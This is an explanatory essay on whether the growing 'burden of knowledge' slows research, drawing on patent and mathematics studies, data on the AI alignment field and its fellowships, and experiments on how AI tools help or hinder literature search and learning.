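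Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, compared the change in team size in subfields where the Soviets were strong with the change in other subfields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average team size rose from 1.3 to 1.7 in the Soviet-strong subfields and from 1.3 to 1.5 elsewhere. The shared rise of 0.2 could come from email, funding rules or habits of co-authorship, so only the additional 0.2 counts as an effect of the Soviet collapse. They found that teams grew more in the Soviet-strong subfields. Mathematicians there also increased their citations of earlier Soviet work by more than others did, and became more specialised.

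This result is the best evidence that the burden of knowledge is real. Cheaper communication or changes in academic credit could explain it only if they had favoured exactly the subfields in which the Soviets were strong. Larger machines can't explain it, because mathematicians need little equipment. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, the version published in 2016, concludes that an outward-moving frontier increases the returns to collaboration.

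But the Soviet collapse brought mathematicians to the United States as well as papers. Borjas and Doran studied those who arrived after 1992 and found that Americans working on the same subjects became less productive. More of these Americans moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing, and they became less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' work made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of mathematics grew much.

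Competition of this kind might also have changed how mathematicians worked. People who feel crowded may retreat into a niche, which would look like specialisation, and teams grow when newcomers join American colleagues. In a later study of how American mathematicians moved between topics, Borjas and Doran pointed out that, in theory, new ideas can attract people to a subject, while scarce jobs and journal space can drive them away. The rise in citations of Soviet work favours the knowledge explanation, since people competing for a job don't need to read each other's older papers. The Soviet collapse therefore very probably caused teams to grow, most likely through new knowledge, with competition as a possible contributor.

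The size of the effect under ordinary conditions is harder to estimate, because in this case decades of results arrived within a few years, for people who had already finished their training. When knowledge grows gradually, universities can adjust what they teach, and each generation of students can choose its specialties accordingly.

### When breadth pays

The same event helped to answer whether specialists or generalists do better work, a question the team-size studies leave open. Earlier research had supported both. Generalists have more ideas to combine, and specialists understand theirs more deeply. *Creativity at the knowledge frontier* (2019), by Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, proposed that the answer depends on how fast a field is changing. Using the mathematicians again, they found that generalists performed best where change was slow, and that specialists gained an advantage when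 change sped up.

A likely reason is that researchers have to keep their knowledge current. Someone who has mastered three slow-moving areas can use all three for years, but if the areas produce important results every month, keeping up takes most of the time they would have spent combining them. Teodoridis and colleagues also considered competition for scarce resources, which the Soviet arrivals would have increased, so the time needed to keep up may not be the only cause.

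The result complicates Jones's model, in which the value of breadth, β, is constant. If breadth is worth less when a field moves quickly, researchers may specialize because new knowledge arrives fast, even if the total amount is modest. A young, fast-moving field could then produce specialists as readily as an old one.

### Could institutions be to blame?

The most general objection to the burden of knowledge is that nearly all of these trends are real but result from the way universities and funders run science. The people who review grants and papers tend to favour those they already know, so the same group keeps its position and grows older. Cautious funders prefer large, incremental projects to risky ones. As more people apply for a limited number of places, institutions add hurdles before anyone can work independently. Researchers would then start later, stay in one field and work in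 larger groups, even if reaching the frontier took no more learning than before. The cause matters because reform could undo these institutional effects but couldn't reduce how much researchers need to learn.

University admissions and the citation rewards for staying put both fit this view, but the patent records fit it much less well. Grant committees have little influence over a company's engineers, yet Jones found that teams grew and first patents came later across every type of patent owner. A decline in institutions also doesn't explain why mathematicians' teams grew more in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong. Institutions may well have added to the trends within universities, where nobody has separated their effect from that of the burden of knowledge.

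A second objection is that specialists can trade, and so benefit from each other's knowledge without years of study. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one, and a programmer can write software without knowing how chips are made. On this view, specialisation speeds research up, and most of it takes place through purchases that don't appear in lists of authors.

This is true of much knowledge, and it exposes a weakness in Jones's citation trees, which include every earlier patent behind an invention whether or not the inventor had to understand it. But inventors with large trees do work in larger teams, and they would have no reason to if tools relieved the whole burden. A finished product can replace a colleague when its makers foresaw the problem. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor couldn't buy the chip design they needed for the first microprocessor, because nobody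 had made one.

The strongest objection is that none of these studies measures how much faster research would go if the burden disappeared. Jones points out that patents per American research worker fell by about 50% after 1975. He thinks the growth of teams could account for this, since inventors kept patenting about as often but shared each patent with more people. By his own figures, though, team growth seems to explain only about half of the fall. Teams that grow by 17% a decade are 37% larger after two decades, which reduces patents per inventor by about 27%. The rest of the fall could come from good ideas running out, research workers whose work never leads to patents, or badly run institutions.

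## Whether alignment research is held back by the breadth it needs

Jones could look for a burden of knowledge in patents because the patent office had kept the same kind of record for decades, but alignment research has no such archive. About three quarters of the organisations listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) began in 2021 or later, and much of their work never reaches a journal. Kirchner and colleagues, who mapped the field's literature in 2022, observed that researchers often publish preprints and blog posts instead (cited in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*). The usual signs of a burden (slow entry, narrow specialties, large teams and difficulty in changing subject) are therefore only partly visible in alignment, and nobody has collected figures for several of them.

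### A small field with many specialties

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, compared with about 300 in the same author's estimate for 2022. Technical AI safety is somewhat broader than alignment because it also includes security and tests for dangerous abilities. The author made an intuitive guess for each organisation based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output.

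The result is probably too low. One reader noticed that the author keeps raising the figures for past years after learning of groups that already existed, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. The choice of definition affects the count even more. ETO's *AI safety*, a country-by-country count from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition and finds 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, about a fifth of the world total.

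Alignment researchers work on very different things. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue, sorts the field into more than 70 research agendas. Some researchers break down the activity inside a model into parts that people can interpret. Others monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer, or try to prove what a training process would achieve with unlimited resources. If 600 people were divided evenly among the agendas, each agenda would have about eight. The *Shallow Review* website estimates that between 2 and 20 researchers work full-time on weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

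The catalogue is more reliable on how the field divides than on exact numbers. Each entry got only about two hours of work, and a reader from AE Studio complained that three titles listed under the company's agenda did not exist.

Alignment research may have so many agendas because there is too much for one person to learn and researchers have specialised, or because they haven't agreed on how to approach the problem. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, by John Wentworth, points out that people in a field without a shared framework must spend a lot of time explaining why they chose their approach, and must read widely to understand why others chose differently. They read to compare starting points, whereas under the burden of knowledge newcomers read to catch up with researchers who have already gone a long way from one starting point.

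Jones measured specialisation in individuals by calculating how often inventors changed patent class. Nobody has published an equivalent study that follows alignment researchers from paper to paper and calculates how often they change research agenda.

### How soon newcomers contribute

The best data on newcomers come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with about 100 experienced mentors. The autumn 2026 programme lasts ten weeks, and MATS invites applications from technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning. MATS's May 2026 analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, shows how many fellows had published at least once since taking part. Some fellows stayed for an extension.

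| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – |

Cohort 9 had had about six months to publish, and cohort 6 about two years. Some newcomers therefore publish within months, but most take longer. Across cohorts 5 to 8, 69% had published. Fellows who took the extension did better in every cohort, perhaps because they had more time with a mentor or because the more promising fellows stayed on.

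A publication can also be as modest as a forum post. In a 2024 MATS survey of 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Of the fellows in the spring 2024 extension, 75% had released a paper, a forum post or code, and MATS reports that a conference accepted the work of 57% of those who had.

These figures also leave out what the fellows learned before they arrived. In the 2024 survey, 40% of the alumni had a master's degree and 20% a doctorate. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made around 120 offers (MATS, 2026). In the two most recent cohorts with data, the score for an applicant's existing publications was the strongest predictor of whether they published afterwards. A fellow who publishes a year after joining may have spent six years learning to program, run experiments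 and write papers. A fair comparison with Jones's inventors would need the age at which alignment researchers make their first contribution, which nobody has published.

Alumni give a mixed account of what they lacked. In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 said the programme had increased their research or technical skill, the most common answer, but 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Employers also seem not to require proof of a contribution. Of the 18 respondents who had most recently finished an extension, 94% worked at an AI safety organisation, although only a third had published. The survey attracted successful alumni, so these shares overstate the results for fellows in general.

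### Team size

The best-known papers in the field have long author lists. *What holds AI safety together?* covers 200 influential safety papers from 2015 to 2025, collected by doctoral students in social science. The papers have 1,815 different authors, so the average paper has at least nine. In AI as a whole, the average rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026).

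The students' sample doesn't show that alignment needs twice as many specialists per paper as the rest of AI, because they picked papers that practitioners treat as the canon, and influential papers tend to have larger teams in any field. Readers objected that 200 papers was too few and that the sample might miss much of the work from fellowships, including about 185 papers from MATS alone. Many of the canonical papers also come from companies, which list more authors whatever the subject. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that AI preprints from industry went from about 4.6 authors in 2021 to over 8 in 2024, while academic ones went from about 4 to 5 by 2025.

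Jones's prediction concerns the average number of authors per paper over time, but no one has published yearly averages for alignment papers. Those averages would also need to be compared with averages for other AI papers from the same kinds of institution, because a project that trains a large model needs many engineers regardless of how many fields it draws on.

### Moving between subfields

The studies of the pivot penalty found that researchers who move far from their earlier work tend to have less impact. Nobody has calculated this penalty for people who enter alignment from other fields or switch agendas within it.

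The organisers of MATS evidently expect applicants from distant fields to do worse. They multiply the research-skills score of applicants to the empirical track by 1 if their experience is directly relevant to the projects they want to join, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. The adjusted score makes up half of the total. The organisers have not measured how much worse outsiders do, though, so the multipliers reflect only their beliefs. Mentors in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, gave most weight to mathematics and research skill, while those working on the control and oversight of AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

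The best-measured boundary is between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers mostly study loss of control, deception and catastrophic risk, while ethics researchers concentrate on bias, injustice and accountability in systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83% of collaborations were within one community. A safety researcher could reach 17% of ethics researchers within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

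The division is real but less stark than the first figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had keywords from both sides in their work. Roytburg and Miller also warn that very few people connect the communities, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities. But with shuffled labels the share was still 53%. Most of that dependence arises because, in co-authorship generally, a few people write with a great many others.

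Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score the content of 3,555 safety and ethics papers on how far each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 59 as serious attempts to bridge the fields. These scores are limited evidence of missing breadth, because they do not separate papers that the other field would have helped from papers to which it was irrelevant. A paper about the internal structure of a language model, for example, may ignore ethics because ethics has no bearing on its question. A comparison with other neighbouring fields, such as economics and sociology, would help show whether so little engagement is unusual.

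The gap between ethics and safety researchers may come from disagreement rather than a shortage of knowledge. Some ethics researchers think that work on speculative risks takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms, and some safety researchers think that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Researchers could test this by looking at where the two sides collaborate least. Collaboration should be rarest where one side's techniques are hardest to master, as in the mathematics of interpretability, if the obstacle is learning, and where priorities conflict most, even if the methods are simple, if the obstacle is disagreement.

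Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do describe researchers in one community rediscovering concepts the other already has, a problem that either cause would produce. They do not count how often this happens.

### The case for wide knowledge

Wentworth has made the fullest case that alignment researchers need to know many fields. His *Study Guide* is for students who want to work on problems that nobody yet understands. He argues that if a field's existing tools could solve such a problem, somebody would have solved it already. The solution must therefore need tools from other fields, and because nobody can tell in advance which ones, a researcher should learn a great many.

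Wentworth's list starts with programming, linear algebra, differential equations, convex optimisation, probability and microeconomics. It continues with causality, information theory, machine learning, algorithms, game theory and control theory. He includes biology because cells and organisms are agents that evolved without a designer, and economics because it supplies mathematical models of how agents interact. Linear algebra alone took him three textbooks and two courses, and he then took two more courses on linear systems.

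In the comments on the *Study Guide*, a reader asked how long the material would take to learn. Wentworth answered that most of it had taken him five or six years, starting in the last years of high school. He said that saving more than a year or two would require better teaching materials. Another commenter thought the list was too long for anyone to cover in a reasonable time and recommended finding a mentor who could say what to learn next. A third advised students to study one or two small topics in extreme depth, because some insights come only to people who have gone past the basics.

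Unlike Jones, Wentworth doesn't expect students who study many fields to reach the frontier of each. He thinks they get most of the benefit from the first exposure or two, because afterwards they know what questions people in the field ask and what to look up. A student who spent six months on each of twelve fields would finish in six years, whereas reaching the frontier of all twelve would take several lifetimes.

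Five or six years is also shorter than the usual route from high school to a doctorate. One unusually diligent student could therefore finish the most demanding reading list in alignment, though not if alignment required frontier knowledge of everything on it. There is little evidence that even this much study is necessary. Wentworth says that alignment researchers give wildly different advice, usually based on their own route into the field, and that his guide suits people who want to do theoretical work like his. Nobody has compared people who studied this way with equally able people who began research sooner and learned each subject when they needed it. One reader returned after four years to say that they had in effect studied the list, enjoyed it and found it useful for modelling the world, but did not yet know whether it would help them improve the world.

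### The case that the frontier is close

A new topic in alignment can gain a small literature within a year. One example is emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes this agenda as new and lists 17 publications on it up to November 2025. A newcomer to the topic who already knew how to train a language model had very little to catch up on.

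The field also seems to consider people qualified after fairly little experience. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compared AI agents with 28 people who each had at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant problem, though it warns that they may not represent the strongest researchers.

The admissions data from MATS point weakly in the same direction. Applicants who did well on a coding test were more likely to get in, but mentors later rated them no higher than other fellows. All the application data together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. If what people knew on arrival were the main limit on their research, it should predict their performance better. But the comparison covers only people who were admitted, and selection had already removed the applicants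 who knew least.

Old knowledge may also lose its value quickly. The *Shallow review* keeps a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, and one group of theorists it describes worries that methods for interpreting the internals of today's models will not transfer if future AI runs on a different kind of hardware. Each such change would reduce depth in Jones's model. Researchers could test this by measuring the age of the references in alignment papers, as was done for physics in the quantum era, but nobody has published that calculation either. The results would need careful interpretation, since authors in a new field cite recent papers partly because there are few old ones.

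Early publication shows that newcomers can soon reach some part of the frontier, but not necessarily the part where the important problems are. These data might also fail to show any effect of missing breadth. If an idea depends on knowing two areas and nobody knows both, nobody has the idea, so there is no late paper or stalled project to count. The study of generalist mathematicians also suggests that a fast-moving field can be easy to enter but hard to know broadly.

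### Other limits that resemble a burden of knowledge

If alignment research is progressing more slowly than it should, the burden of knowledge may not be the cause. Several other problems would have similar effects, and AI that taught people faster or supplied missing expertise would do little to solve them.

Adding people may speed up alignment research less than it speeds up some other kinds of work, where four times as many people finish in roughly a quarter of the time. There are so many possible approaches to alignment, and so little agreement about which will work, that a talented newcomer may start another one instead of speeding up those already under way. If each of ten approaches needs 30 years, starting an eleventh that also needs 30 doesn't make success come any sooner. In practice some approaches will take less time than others, so new people help a little, but much less than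 in proportion to their number.

Such a field would have many small groups that seldom work together, but so would a field of narrow specialists who cannot follow each other's work. More than half of the active organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* have five or fewer full-time researchers. The number of organisations has grown faster than the number of people, at 24% a year against 21%. But the analysis assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, so the difference in growth only means that newer organisations are smaller. Many of them are university groups or start-ups, which are small in every field.

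To separate the two explanations, one could ask leading researchers to describe each other's approaches and have the originators grade the descriptions. If researchers work separately because they don't understand each other's approaches, those who do understand them should collaborate more, and teaching the rest should lead them to collaborate too. If they work separately because their intuitions differ, they should describe each other's approaches accurately and still not collaborate.

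**Incentives to choose easy problems.** In the essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argues that most researchers work on what is tractable instead of what matters. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends several months on how to find out what a model knows when its answers may conceal it. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises she has made no progress, and leaves for governance work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress, and gets more funding. Repeated across the field, this selects for people like Bob, whether or not debate will solve the problem. Wentworth adds that many people glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to approach it, and switch to something easier without noticing.

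Newcomers have reasons to choose work that leads to a paper. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that over 60% of fellows considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. This finding supports the mechanism, but not the claim that the resulting papers miss the important problems. Wentworth assumes that claim in the essay and defends it elsewhere.

His remedy, however, depends on knowledge. He thinks the people who see how to approach the hard problems have roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He has tried training others to that level and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, Alice failed because she did not know enough, and the incentives only determined what happened to her afterwards. But physics departments select for ability as well as teaching physics, and his evidence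 is his impression of the people he has met.

A funding experiment could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers with similar training would receive either ordinary grants or several years of support that did not depend on publications. If the long grants led people to take up hard problems and make progress, incentives were holding them back. If they took up hard problems but made no progress, they might need more knowledge, or the problems might be too hard. A lottery for places on a long course of study would then show whether more learning helps, since the winners and losers would be equally able on average.

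**Weak institutions.** Some forecasters expect most alignment research to happen in a 6-to-12-month period, once AI systems are good enough to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, responds that this forecast assumes AI capability is what is lacking. It argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck to automating alignment research in any meaningful way, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. The argument is about AI systems that do research, but much of it could apply to human researchers. Even a laboratory full of brilliant generalists would achieve little if they could not get access to the right model or if nobody acted on their findings.

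The causes of delays would show whether a lack of knowledge or the institution is the main limit. The microprocessor project, for example, was held up by a lack of knowledge until Faggin joined it. If alignment projects are mostly held up while people wait for permission, access or a decision about a finished result, the institution is at fault. A log of what held up each project would answer much of this question, but no alignment organisation has published one. The two limits can also reinforce each other, because the narrower people's expertise becomes, the more they depend on an institution to bring them together.

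**Computing power and access to models.** A reader's comment on *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* quotes an Anthropic study that tried to list the concepts represented inside one of its models. The researchers estimated that finding all of them would take much more computing power than training the model had. Reading more would not remove that obstacle. MATS also now treats computing as a large part of what a fellow needs. It offered $12,000 for computing over twelve weeks in summer 2026 and $8,000 a month for the autumn, which is nearly twice the rate and more than the $5,000 monthly stipend.

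Limited access is a related constraint, since outsiders often cannot study a company's newest model or see how the company trained it. In the network of 200 influential papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more papers than any other institutions but collaborated less widely than the leading universities. The authors who did most to connect the network often had more than one affiliation, and most of these had moved between sectors mid-career, often between a university and a company. A researcher's output might well rise after such a move, but we could not tell from the rise alone whether it came from working with expert colleagues or from having better access to computers and models.

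A lottery for computing power or model access would be more informative. If the winners produced more without learning anything new or adding specialists, a lack of these resources had been holding them back. If only teams that already covered several fields could use the resources, breadth mattered as well.

### Three kinds of alignment research

The burden of knowledge may be heavier in some parts of alignment research than in others. As Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, much but not all of the field resembles ordinary empirical science.

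**Experiments on current models** make up most of the published work. In the year to November 2025, the *Shallow review* lists 57 outputs on attacking models to see how they misbehave and 44 on one technique for interpreting their internal activity. There is a good case that the burden of knowledge is not heavy here, because people with a technical background can publish within a year or two of joining, new topics open up regularly, and working knowledge of a second field is often enough. The test for lying, for example, needed rules from consumer law but no original legal research. Limited computing power and access to models are more likely to hold this work back than researchers' lack of breadth, though the evidence for this is indirect.

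**Theoretical work** has produced far less. All the theory agendas in the review together list 65 outputs, only slightly more than attacks on models alone. In the field-growth count, only eight of some 600 full-time researchers work in active organisations devoted to the foundations of agency. Lack of knowledge is most likely to limit research here, because a theorist cannot easily replace unfamiliar mathematics with a software package, and the right mathematics may come from a field that nobody has thought to consult. But the incentives Wentworth describes would also explain a shortage of theorists, as would problems so hard that training makes little difference. The only evidence favouring the knowledge explanation over these is Wentworth's own experience.

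**Work that joins several fields** is the hardest to assess because so little of it exists. The same count lists ten people in organisations classed as interdisciplinary, and only 59 of the 3,555 safety and ethics papers were serious attempts to bridge those two fields. A burden of knowledge could explain this scarcity, but the safety and ethics communities also disagree about priorities and publish in different places. A single expert in both fields would remove only the knowledge barrier. Where fields have no such disagreement, as with machine learning and statistics, a team can often borrow a standard method. It needs a specialist mainly when no standard method fits or when nobody on the team can tell whether one does.

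## Using AI to learn and search an unfamiliar field

When a project needs knowledge that nobody on the team has, someone can try to learn it. Suppose a machine-learning researcher wants to test whether a model manipulates its users, but has never studied psychology. They can describe the problem to an AI assistant in their own words and ask what psychologists call it. The assistant can then find papers under that name, summarise them, explain difficult passages, and draft code to analyse an experiment.

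Getting started in an unfamiliar field takes much less effort with AI. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), developers reported that AI tools let them get acquainted with new technologies without researching each one separately. But many also found a steeper learning curve when they used AI to understand a technology.

Tacit skill, which people learn through practice and can't easily write down, is harder to get from an AI assistant. An experienced psychologist might notice that volunteers have guessed a study's purpose and are answering to please the experimenter. A newcomer can read about this problem in a minute and still miss it when it happens.

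Newcomers also struggle to know what to ask. Jones points out that expertise includes a sense of which ingredients suit which problem, so nobody looks in the spice rack for parts to build a rocket. Wentworth considers learning what questions people in a field ask to be the main benefit of a first course. An assistant can list those questions, but the newcomer has to think to ask for the list.

### Finding the papers

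*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tools on a literature search that Schultz had previously led. The earlier search looked for every article that mentions the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe, and found 102. In the summer of 2026, the researchers asked the AI tools for the same list and gave them the exact phrase and the names of the databases. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42 of the articles, Claude's web interface found 7, and all five tools together found 57.

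Most of the missing articles were behind paywalls or other barriers. After the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 79, up from 15. Much alignment research appears in free preprints and forum posts, so these barriers probably matter more when an alignment researcher searches psychology or law. Someone at a small non-profit may have no library login, and their searches would then miss the most articles in the fields they know least.

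The tools in this test were also given the phrase to look for, which a newcomer often doesn't know. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) built a system that takes a whole computer-science paper, generates its own search terms, and follows the references of whatever it finds. Across 250 papers, it found over 80% of the works those papers cited, compared with under 20% for a plain keyword search. But it needed a list of about 10,000 candidates to do so, and the first 100 contained only 22% of the cited works.

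Human reference lists are an imperfect standard too. Sahu and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant each work was to the paper. It rated 51% of the human authors' citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of the works at the top of the best AI lists. Human authors were also 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a direct collaborator. However, nobody checked the relevance ratings against human judgement, and the model was given only the title and abstract of each cited work. Some of its low ratings went to foundational papers, which newcomers especially need.

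In medicine, AI search seems to work better alongside a database than in place of one. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, PubMed, the standard medical index, found 31 relevant papers that no chat tool found, while Claude found 21 that no other source did. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an AI system that combines the statistics of many studies. The system included five of the seven studies in a comparable human analysis, and one relevant preprint from a site the human team had not searched.

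### False references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that between 20% and 91% of the references language models generated in experiments from 2023 to 2025 were false. Recent tools that search before answering do much better. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references in the five searches they scored, but there was one in a sixth search, which they excluded for using forbidden data. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test in cardiology, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were false, all of them after the eleventh.

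Authors don't catch all of these errors. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and 1 in 277 did in early 2026.

A reader can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but noticing that a real paper doesn't support the claim attached to it takes more work. In the weather test, Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about uploaded documents, attributed a quotation to an article that didn't contain it. The quotation came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

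Language models have also tended to favour highly cited papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which older models suggested references for machine-learning papers. The suggested references that really existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the references in the original papers. Highly cited papers are a sensible place to start, but these suggestions may miss the newest work in a field, which has not had time to gather citations.

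### Summarising what they say

Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three tools all 102 articles and asked them to classify each one. The tools recognised all 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in substance. But they also classed many of the 84 passing mentions as substantive, from 40% for Claude to 79% for Codex. A newcomer who relied on these classifications would think scientists had studied the plume far more than they have.

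The tools then wrote literature reviews, and two experts rated them without knowing which tool had written each one. Both experts rated every review higher for accuracy than for insight, but they disagreed about overall quality. One gave Claude's review 4.2 out of 5 for insight and the other gave it 2.5. The researchers partly blame their instructions, which penalised unsupported statements but did not reward interpretation.

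Some errors would have been hard for a newcomer to notice. One review described the plume as warm and moist, although the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the articles contain the same mistake, so a newcomer who checked the review against them might have thought it was correct. Another review claimed "absolute consensus" on a point where the experts saw none.

AI has done better on narrower questions. OpenScholar, a tool from the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington, searches 45 million open-access papers and cites the passages it uses. In *OpenScholar* (2024), experts compared the tool's answers with 108 answers written by other experts. They preferred the tool's answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, and 51% when it used a much smaller model. The experts valued comprehensive, well-organised answers, which are easier to produce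 than a critical review of a whole literature. A tool that searches only papers would also miss the alignment field's forum posts.

### What programmers learned with an assistant

Good summaries help only if people learn from them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding Trio's concepts, reading code that used it, and finding bugs.

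According to Anthropic, programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding bugs. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught people how the library works.

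They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
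| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix bugs | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, and the twelve in the last three about 33%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose how to use the assistant, those who learned more may have been more curious or able to begin with. The first twelve did only about as well as the programmers without AI. Asking for explanations may have prevented the loss, but the experiment gives little reason to think it improved on learning without AI.

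Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as possible, and the participants had no reason to care about Trio after the experiment. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which can complete a task without the user having to think of any questions.

### Similar and contrary results

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller loss in arithmetic. In the better controlled of its two experiments with fractions, people had GPT-5's help with 11 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who worked alone throughout. The loss was concentrated among those who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications.

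The loss can also last beyond the session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used AI scored lower on a quiz straight after a programming session and again on a later test. By then, 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of code, compared with 4% of the other students.

The design of the assistant seems to matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower than other students on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable loss on the exam. As with Trio, the better way of using AI avoided harm but produced no clear gain, despite the large improvement in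 practice.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) did find a gain. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. On a test without AI, students who had been allowed to use AI for the essay got about 64% of the questions right, compared with 56% for the rest. A week later, their lead had shrunk from 7 percentage points to 4, and the smaller lead narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first result is somewhat uncertain because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the test. Leaving out everyone who admitted to this cuts the gain by almost half. But nobody broke the rules in the test a week later.

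Contractor and Reyes compared this gain with the results of 14 other studies and calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, although many such studies used specially designed tutors instead of an ordinary chatbot. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm once people lost access to AI, and a modest benefit for those with less education.

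Differences in study time may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time and most students used all of it, so those with AI could spend less of it writing and more reading and searching. When people can stop when they finish the work, AI lets them stop sooner. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, AI users spent about half as long on one task as those without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a learning platform and found that students spent less time on mathematics problems that AI could easily solve and learned less from them.

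Prior skill may also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower progress among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite contests. Alignment researchers who enter a new field are often experts in their old field and beginners in the new one, so it is hard to know which group they would resemble.

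### From a first lesson to the frontier

These experiments tested people on fractions, a software library and introductory science, where the examiners already knew the answers. None followed anyone to the frontier of a field. Someone who passes such a test can complete a task in the field, but to reach the frontier they would also have to know which questions are still open and recognise when a result is new. In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge depends on the effort needed to reach the frontier, and nobody has measured how much AI reduces that effort.

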